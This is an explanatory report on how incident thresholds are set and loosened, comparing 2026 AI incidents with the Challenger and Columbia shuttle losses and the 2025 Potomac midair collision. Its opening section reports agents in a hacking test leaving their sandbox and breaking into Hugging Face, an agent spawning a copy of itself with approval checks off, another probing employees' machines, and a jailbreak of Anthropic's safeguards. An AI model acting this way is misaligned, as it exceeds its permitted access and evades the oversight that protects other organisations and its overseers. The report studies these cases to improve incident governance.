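# How AI failures come to be tolerated: setting and revising incident thresholds

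## What an incident threshold is and who sets it

An incident threshold is the line between failures that an organisation treats as routine and failures that somebody must report, escalate or act on. Every organisation that runs complicated systems has such thresholds, written or not, because these systems fail in small ways every day and nobody can stop work for each failure. Aviation and medicine adopted formal reporting rules decades ago. Thresholds for artificial intelligence are new and differ between companies and jurisdictions, and developers revised several of them during 2026 after something had gone wrong.

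On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised an alert about odd network traffic inside the company's research systems. Responders traced the traffic to agents (AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or browsing, over many steps). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from other systems. They had turned a shared software service into a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's technical report on the episode, agents in the same kind of test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

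The other decision came on June 12, when the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are a developer's measures to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring use. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, a day after the government lifted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

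When people decided to let the test continue and to take the product off the market, they knew of no damage from either event.

### The terms

People who work on AI failures disagree about what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they fall into two groups. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes alleged harms and near harms, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many policymakers borrow, includes only events that led to harm. This report uses the broader definition.

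A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or one last safeguard. A precursor is an observable event that tends to come before serious harm. The two overlap, but the difference matters in practice. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and a single firewall stops it from reaching a hospital's network, most people would recognise that as a near miss. An agent bypassing a network restriction to fetch a missing file is a precursor. Serious harm was not close, so the only reason to act is what such behaviour tends to lead to.

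Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads, such as an email or web page, so that the AI will follow them. An outsider plants these instructions to make the model act against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get past the developer's safeguards.

An accepted risk is a known fault that an organisation has decided, formally or tacitly, to live with. Anthropic has formally accepted the risk of jailbreaks. When it released Fable 5, it stated that probably no model could be made immune to them, and it aimed instead to keep them narrow or hard to find. Above all, it hoped to avoid a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests. Tacit acceptance is harder to spot because nobody formally approves it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" for the gradual process by which an organisation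 comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal.

A red line, the opposite of an accepted risk, is a threshold that should trigger a fixed response when crossed, such as stopping a test or withholding a model, regardless of the drawbacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition no matter how carefully people manage them.

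### Four choices in every threshold

Whoever sets a threshold has to decide which events count. Under a harm-based threshold, an event counts only once damage, injury or death has occurred. The European Union's AI Act mostly works this way. Its definition of a "serious incident" requires a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Under a precursor-based threshold, an event counts because it raises the chance of harm, whether or not harm followed. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has one such clause alongside three that require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it.

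A capability threshold is a level of measured model ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. A test score can cross it before anyone has put the model to use, so no event is needed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers use capability as a stand-in for risk, and that it often leaves out circumstances such as which attackers are active and what they want.

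The three types of threshold are crossed at different stages on the way to an accident. A capability threshold gives the most warning but has the loosest connection to any particular harm. A harm-based threshold has the firmest connection, since few people will dispute that a death matters, but it can only help with accidents after the first. Precursors fall in between, and most of the disputes over AI incidents in 2026 concern them.

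A threshold also depends on what counts as one incident. If a model gives ten thousand people the same slightly wrong advice about a medicine, that could be one incident or ten thousand, and each of the ten thousand may be too small to report. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled when an incident begins and ends or how to count a recurring failure. Some thresholds apply to total harm. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, set its threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's safety framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A threshold on total harm can in principle catch small harms that add up, but only if someone records and adds them, and thresholds on single events let them go unrecorded.

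The choice of who decides partly determines what information the decision is based on. An engineer on shift can check the logs and tell a broken test from an attack, but usually works for the team or company whose work would have to stop. A regulator has less to lose from a halt but often sees only what the developer or a third party passes on. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI committed to writing down who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. The lack of such a list until then suggests that these arrangements had been informal.

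The designer's last decision is how to respond when a line is crossed, which may mean a log entry, a report to an authority, a pause or a withdrawal. The designer also has to say what happens when nobody is sure whether the line has been crossed. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if the most severe kind of alert pages them and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue and comes close to a red line, with proof of a false alert as the one exception.

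### Missed warnings and false alarms

Raising an incident threshold reduces false alarms, which can overwhelm responders and stop useful work for no reason, but it also lets more real warnings pass as routine. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

Suppose an AI developer's monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a week, and 10 of them are real, meaning that an agent was trying to get out of its sandbox. The system gives each alert a suspicion score, and people read only the alerts that score above a threshold. Reading one takes 20 minutes. If the threshold is high, people see only the very suspicious alerts, and lowering it adds the moderately suspicious ones.

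| | High setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts that reach a person | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real warnings that reach a person | 6 | 9 |
| Real warnings missed | 4 | 1 |
| Alerts read for each real warning found | about 18 | about 112 |
| Staff time per week | 35 hours | 336 hours |

Lowering the threshold finds three more real warnings and takes 301 more hours of reading, about 100 hours per warning. That time is well spent if a missed warning leads to a break-in at another company, but perhaps not if nine in ten escape attempts would have failed at the next barrier. With a new kind of system, nobody has the records needed to work out what a missed warning leads to.

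The table also assumes that someone reads every alert. If the same developer has two analysts with 80 hours a week between them, at the high setting they finish early and find six real warnings. At the low setting they get through only 240 of 1,009 alerts and, if they read them in the order they arrive, find about two real warnings. So with a fixed staff, the more sensitive setting finds fewer real warnings. The analysts could recover most of the loss by reading the most suspicious alerts first, but that would in effect raise the threshold again without any record of the change.

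Security teams call this problem alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cites measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack, compared with one in 1,000 in the table's invented numbers. When real attacks are that rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The survey's measures of fatigue include the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which would include the two analysts' other 769.

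A better detector, one that separates real from harmless more cleanly, can reduce both errors together. Shifting the line on the same detector cannot.

A low threshold can burden users rather than staff, when the model turns down reasonable questions. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything that looks like a dangerous hacking task. It deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the June order, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

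Anthropic made the same complaint about the order itself, on a larger scale. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases if that standard applied across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the reasoning holds if, as the company claims, every current safeguard has some narrow jailbreak, because a threshold that every model crosses can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

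### Staff, company frameworks and the law

For AI, three bodies set these thresholds, and the developer's own staff set most of them. They grade alerts hour by hour, usually with no outsider watching. When OpenAI tested a new monitoring system on past misbehaviour, it judged everything the system missed to be low-severity. In one case, an agent had started a second copy of itself with the approval checks off, for no good reason. In another, an agent looking for a missing resource logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to get into machines belonging to other employees. The first case does look minor, but in the second the agent tried to cross a boundary it had no reason to cross, and on a precursor-based view the attempt's failure doesn't justify a low grade.

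Outsiders rarely get to argue such points. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, notes that when a developer keeps incident reports internal, nobody else can analyse them or hold the developer to account. Axios reported the June 27 decision by on-call staff two months later, on August 26, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The second body is the same company, acting more formally. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models, and companies have since published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. A published threshold can embarrass the company in a way that a judgement on a night shift can't, but it may still be hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the thresholds differ so much between companies that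 third parties struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 20% for how well it defines the risk the company will tolerate. The reviewers objected, among other things, that "thousands" of deaths is not a precise number. In September 2026 OpenAI added a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company decides which examples to report, and it began with six.

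Legislators and regulators are the third group that sets thresholds. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain events, and New York has adopted California's definition. The June order was also law, but no published threshold had specified in advance which jailbreaks would lead to a recall. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

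Governments can require AI incidents to be reported without explicitly covering near misses, hazardous situations or precursors, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of government practice, scores the reporting duty and this wider coverage separately. Older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to detect trouble, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

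## The Space Shuttle's O-rings: how a known fault became an accepted risk

Collecting reports of near misses does little good if the people who read them keep deciding that each one is tolerable. In 1981, NASA learned that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, which were seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters. Over the next four years, its engineers measured the damage, tested how much of it a seal could survive and approved one flight after another. On January 28, 1986, one of the seals failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

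### The original line

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup for the first, and putty in front of them was meant to keep the heat off. According to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also had a general requirement that most of the shuttle's systems be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. The original standard was therefore no damage to the rings and a working backup.

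The second O-ring, the backup, was the first to come into doubt. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with high-pressure water and found that the two halves of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together as the design assumed. The resulting gap could leave the second ring out of contact. Thiokol thought this unimportant. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called the unchanged design "unacceptable" and then wrote two memos of protest for his branch chief to sign. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

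In late 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work once pressure had built up. They moved the joint into the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. This broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, a week before the next launch. The official who signed the waiver later said that people in the programme had considered the booster one of their smallest worries. Many managers still assumed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

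### From no erosion to 0.090 inch

Erosion, the burning away of rubber by hot gas, first appeared on the second flight, in November 1981. A primary ring had lost 0.053 inch of its thickness. Nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with two eroded rings, and this time Thiokol filed a report with calculations. The company estimated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed. Marshall therefore recorded that the erosion was no constraint on future launches. Although the design allowed no erosion, Marshall now accepted up to 0.090 inch, with a margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inch missing, which widened the margin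 but didn't explain the erosion.

NASA's own testing was also making the damage more frequent. To check that the rings were seated, technicians blew air into the joint, and the air left holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the rubber. As they raised the pressure of this check in steps, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it let them confirm that the rings were in place.

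In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch yet. Gas got past a primary ring and left soot behind it, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight could show the same thing. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Marshall's managers reviewed an 18-page analysis, which was cut to a single chart for the top-level review. The chart did not mention temperature.

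A flight that April exceeded the limit. When Thiokol took the booster apart in June, it found a nozzle joint whose primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's own definition, the constraint was supposed to hold until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

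Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint obliged engineers to show, before each flight, that the latest damage was still within their experience. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the calculation should be trusted for the joints between the cases if it had failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had probably been unable to seal from the start, that the low-pressure check had missed this, and that the higher-pressure check would catch it in future. The explanation was plausible, and it allowed everyone to keep the old limit.

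In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When asked why, a Thiokol manager replied, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry five days before Challenger's launch marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up in the last review.

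### The night before the launch

The forecast for January 28 was for temperatures in the twenties. On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. In the Commission's account, which relies on testimony from people at all three sites, George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

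Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Lund later explained that the company was used to proving to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it had found itself trying, and failing, to prove that the motor would fail.

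Better use of the data might have helped. People on the call compared the launch temperatures of the flights that had come back with damage and saw no pattern, because one had launched at 75°F. They left out the undamaged flights. With those included, three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The Commission made that comparison after the accident, when it knew what to look for, so the figure slightly overstates the evidence. But Thiokol had named cold as a factor a year earlier, and it had all the data needed in its files before Challenger launched with the joint at about 31°F.

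### Vaughan's mechanism

The Commission blamed bad decisions and poor communication by managers, who had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Diane Vaughan at first thought much the same. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) that she had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct but found something else in the documents at the National Archives. That research led to her 1996 book on the normalization of deviance, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Writers on AI security now apply the term to products sold with a known flaw.

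In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), a summary of the book for wildland firefighters, Vaughan describes a cycle. A part comes back with damage that the design did not predict, and engineers treat it as a possible sign of danger. They analyse it, find a cause, work out how much damage the part can take, and reclassify the damage as acceptable in an official document. The next flight lands safely, and when it too shows damage, the engineers compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the design standard. Each decision seemed correct and routine to the people who made it, and people saw only in retrospect that the decisions had all moved away from the design standard. Vaughan thinks the decisive step was the first, when people who expected no damage found some and accepted it.

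The warnings were also easy to discount. Several clean flights would follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Engineers thought the run of weather before the cold launch of January 1985 was a freak event, so they did not expect to need data on cold. By mid-1985 erosion was so common that it reassured them, because the joint was behaving as they had predicted.

Vaughan's most disputed claim is that all this happened because people followed the rules. In her words, "It was conformity". NASA had a written procedure for accepting residual risk, and the engineers who protested on the last night had themselves certified the earlier flights under it. The same rules required a quantified case, which Boisjoly could not make from his photographs of soot. Had managers believed they were compromising safety to keep to the schedule, they could have waited for the next afternoon's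 launch window, when the forecast was 40 to 50 degrees.

Vaughan goes too far, though, in saying that managers followed every launch decision rule. NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about any launch constraint, and the Commission found that Marshall did not do so. The two senior officials responsible for approving the launch did not know that the constraint existed or that Mulloy had waived it six times. Still, NASA's rules permitted the large steps (the reclassification, the fail-safe waiver and the flight reviews). The rules included a procedure for flying with a fault, so people could greatly loosen the standard for acceptable risk without breaking any of them.

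### What 24 clean flights prove

The 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited left a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the risk of loss per flight, or roughly one in eight or nine. This assumes that every flight had the same chance *p* of ending in loss and that flights were independent, so the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)^24. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117.

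The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman also had figures for earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed in nearly 2,900 flights. Leaving out the early failures of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for a mature rocket, and each shuttle launch used two.

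| Chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | Feynman's rate for mature rockets, doubled for two boosters | 38% |
| About 1 in 8.5 | The 95% upper bound | 5% |

The record was unsurprising under the first three assumptions, so it gave little reason to prefer one over another. Someone who initially thought the managers' and engineers' figures equally likely would, after 24 clean flights, have favoured the managers' figure by 56 to 44. To show from a clean record alone that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000, at the same 95% level, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in its loss. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing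 that many would have been about one in a million.

The damage to the O-rings was better evidence of the risk than the safe landings were. Managers claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that should not have cracked it at all, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

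### Near misses in the laboratory

Managers under pressure to fly had reasons to interpret the record favorably. Experiments suggest that people do so even without that pressure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one and rated the manager who failed lower than both, even though only luck separated the failure from the near miss.

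In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect people's later choices. In one, everyone received the same data on the chance of failure, and one group also read about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and more often took the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from calculated risk. A person can accept the stated probability of failure and still worry less about it after reading about a few near misses.

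An escape can be evidence of safety. If a barrier stops the damage every time, engineers are right to trust it more. How much more depends on arithmetic like that of the 24 flights, and a handful of escapes usually justifies only a small change. The way people describe an escape also matters. Using scenarios about hurricanes and oil rigs in storms, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The wording on a reporting form may therefore affect whether the report does any good.

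### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, and no booster seal destroyed a shuttle again. The agency also replaced or moved the managers involved, set up a database of anomalies, let engineers attend every level of the flight reviews and brought astronauts into the final decision to launch. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

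Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. Vaughan (2006) recounts in *NASA Revisited* that NASA had repeatedly classed the strikes as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. During Columbia's final flight, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing. Managers refused because they had decided that any damage would only need repair after landing. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam at a press conference, doubted that it could have been the cause, and said of the earlier strikes, "We were comfortable with it."

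So NASA learned the lesson about the O-rings but not about its own organisation. Vaughan, who worked on the official investigation, argues in *System Effects* that the 1986 reforms targeted individual managers and procedures but not the budgets and schedules that had shaped managers' choices. The Commission had also asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each centre with its own safety staff, paid for by the activities they were meant to check.

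### The objection from hindsight

Challenger and Columbia are famous because they ended in disaster. NASA found anomalies on many parts after every mission, and the shuttle could not have kept flying if the agency had stopped for each one. Nearly all the faults it accepted did no serious harm. A theory based on the two disasters may only describe how engineers ordinarily work with imperfect machines, and a fair test would have to include the accepted faults that did no serious harm.

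Feynman supplied part of such a test when he found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. At first NASA certified a part for half the time that two samples had run without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it allowed the blades to run for the full time that the earliest cracked set had run. Then it stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, which had never happened. Yet no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, and by the time Feynman wrote, a new blade shape seemed to have stopped the cracking. This supports Vaughan's view that the process is common, but it counts against treating the process alone as a forecast of disaster.

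Even the people closest to the O-rings did not know that a disaster was coming. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that if a joint between the cases failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be "a jump ball" whether it held, and that people could die. But he told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, within the range of past experience.

There was a narrower warning sign before the accident. The 0.090-inch limit rested on a prediction, and the joint that lost 0.171 inch proved the prediction wrong. A rule that grounded the shuttle whenever damage exceeded the figure used to justify flying would have stopped flights in the summer of 1985 and let most of the other anomalies pass. It would not have grounded the shuttle over foam strikes, because NASA had never worked out how hard a strike the wing could take and so had no figure to compare them with.

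## Near misses over Washington: what aviation's reporting systems caught and missed

The managers who kept the shuttle flying received the O-ring damage reports themselves and could have stopped the flights. In civil aviation, a pilot or controller who sees a near miss usually works for a different organisation from the people who could remove its cause, and may fear punishment for reporting it. The United States has run a system for collecting these reports since 1976 and later added several others. For years, these systems held reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

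### A reporting system outside the regulator

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, after its pilots and a controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but airlines had no way of passing such warnings to one another. The warning also reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

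The FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, so people who report their own mistakes deal with an agency that cannot take away their licences. Anyone involved in flying can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Specialists at NASA check the reports for urgent hazards, merge accounts of the same event, remove details that would identify people and post the results in a public database. They also send alerts to whoever could fix a hazard, but they cannot order a fix.

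People who file reports have two protections. First, a federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it but waives the fine or suspension for someone who filed promptly, broke the rule unintentionally and has a clean recent record. The FAA treats filing as a sign of "a constructive attitude".

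ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017, more than 1,800 a week, according to AOPA. Linda Connell, who directed the system until 2018, told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days. They fully processed only 20%, contacting the reporter, writing a summary and adding it to the database. Funding had been flat since 1997. The public database therefore contains only what analysts selected from the events people chose to report, so nobody can use it to calculate how often something happens.

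The reports have changed how airlines fly. AOPA credits them with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans crews from non-essential talk and tasks during critical phases of flight. Formal investigations of near misses have also led to changes. In the 1980s, controllers at Washington National cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time on crossing paths, and the 727's captain braked to a stop about 130 feet from the Potomac River. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended a published chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA issued the first one in 1986. The routes had changed little by 2025, when the helicopter in the collision was following one of them.

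### A 75-foot margin

That route, Route 4, ran down the east bank of the Potomac and under the approach to runway 33, which airliners used less often than the main runway. Helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet above the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it flew out over the water. The chart did not specify how far out helicopters could fly.

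The Army expected its pilots to hold an altitude to within 100 feet, so a pilot could meet that standard and still be off by more than the vertical gap between the helicopter route and the landing path. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Controllers kept helicopters and airplanes apart mainly by "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the jet in sight. The NTSB thinks he was probably looking at a different airplane.

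### What the records held

After the collision, the NTSB gathered records of close encounters near the airport from reports people had filed, radar, and the collision-warning system that airliners carry. The system issues traffic advisories, which prompt the crew to look for another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which direct them to climb or descend.

| Record | What it counted near the airport | Period | Count | Who could see it |
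|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and an FAA programme that pools safety data |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and the pooled programme |
| ASRS | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Public |
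| Army near-miss reports | Any near miss | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Airliners' flight data | Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 | Airlines and the pooled programme |
| Airliners' flight data | Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines and the pooled programme |
| Radar | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and the pooled programme |
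| Radar | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA and the pooled programme |
| Radar, second system | Within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA |

The 15,214 encounters are the largest figure but the least alarming, because a nautical mile is about 6,000 feet and many of those pilots could probably see each other and were following the rules. The 348 passes within 500 feet, an average of 5.6 a month, are harder to dismiss.

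Comparing the rows gives a rough measure of under-reporting. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year on helicopters, close to the 20 or so resolution advisories that helicopters caused each year. Helicopters also caused more than 1,300 traffic advisories a year, or about 74 for each report. Most of those were probably not close calls, so 74 overstates the shortfall, although about half of the airliners using the airport did not record traffic advisories. Pilots seem to have tended to report when the system had told them to manoeuvre, which is a fairly high incident threshold that nobody had set.

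Army crews reported nothing near the airport, although the military made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes there in the 13 months up to the collision. When an airliner's warning system reacted to a helicopter without the same system, nobody routinely told the helicopter's crew.

Those who did file reports described the danger well. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had appeared about 300 feet below the jet on approach, without warning from the controller. The pilot asked for better separation over the river.

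### Why no count became a warning

The FAA's incident threshold for a single event was a near midair collision, defined as a pass within 500 feet or any encounter that a pilot reported as a collision hazard. The FAA also had a tool that scored radar encounters by risk and sent the riskiest to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 the tool flagged 874 encounters near the airport, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers had largely checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking one.

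Nobody had set a threshold for the number of encounters, so a reviewer could accept the 874th encounter for the same reason as the first. The FAA did not routinely combine its radar data on close passes. It also had no standard definition of a close pass, as Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for examining encounters in aggregate and telling control towers where risk was building. It withdrew the process after three months to revise it and had not introduced it nationwide when the NTSB reported in January 2026.

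Washington looked ordinary on the indicators that the FAA did compare across airports. It had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the warning system does not issue these advisories to a descending airliner below 900 feet, to avoid nuisance alarms near the ground. Jets approaching runway 33 crossed Route 4 well below that height. A threshold based on this ranking would not have flagged the airport, because the measure left out the place where the aircraft came closest.

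After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a working group of the tower's controllers proposed moving helicopter Route 4 away from the river. Members told the NTSB that they knew of no formal answer, and one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where the 2025 collision later happened. The FAA refused because the term applied only to hazards on the ground. FAA rules also required a yearly review of the chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any.

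The lack of a collision was weak evidence that the route was safe, just as 24 clean shuttle flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was. Suppose each of the 85 closest encounters in the first radar analysis had the same chance *p* of ending in a collision. The chance that all 85 ended safely was (1 − *p*)^85, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.5%. At that rate, 26 such encounters a year would produce a collision about every 13 months, and the record could not rule this out. A longer clean record would rule out lower collision rates, but the near-miss experiments described earlier suggest that people would have drawn more comfort from each safe pass than the arithmetic allows.

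The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace over 11 years, and 90 of them described close calls with helicopters, so a careful analyst could have missed them. The NTSB also pointed out that nobody could properly compare risk between airports without a common measure. The radar data were more useful, since an analyst could have mapped the closest passes without knowing where a collision would happen.

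### Whether reporting reduces harm

ASRS began nationwide all at once, so researchers can't compare US airlines with and without it. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but in that time airlines also adopted better simulators, ground-proximity alarms and collision warnings. The case for reporting in aviation rests mostly on examples like the sterile cockpit rule.

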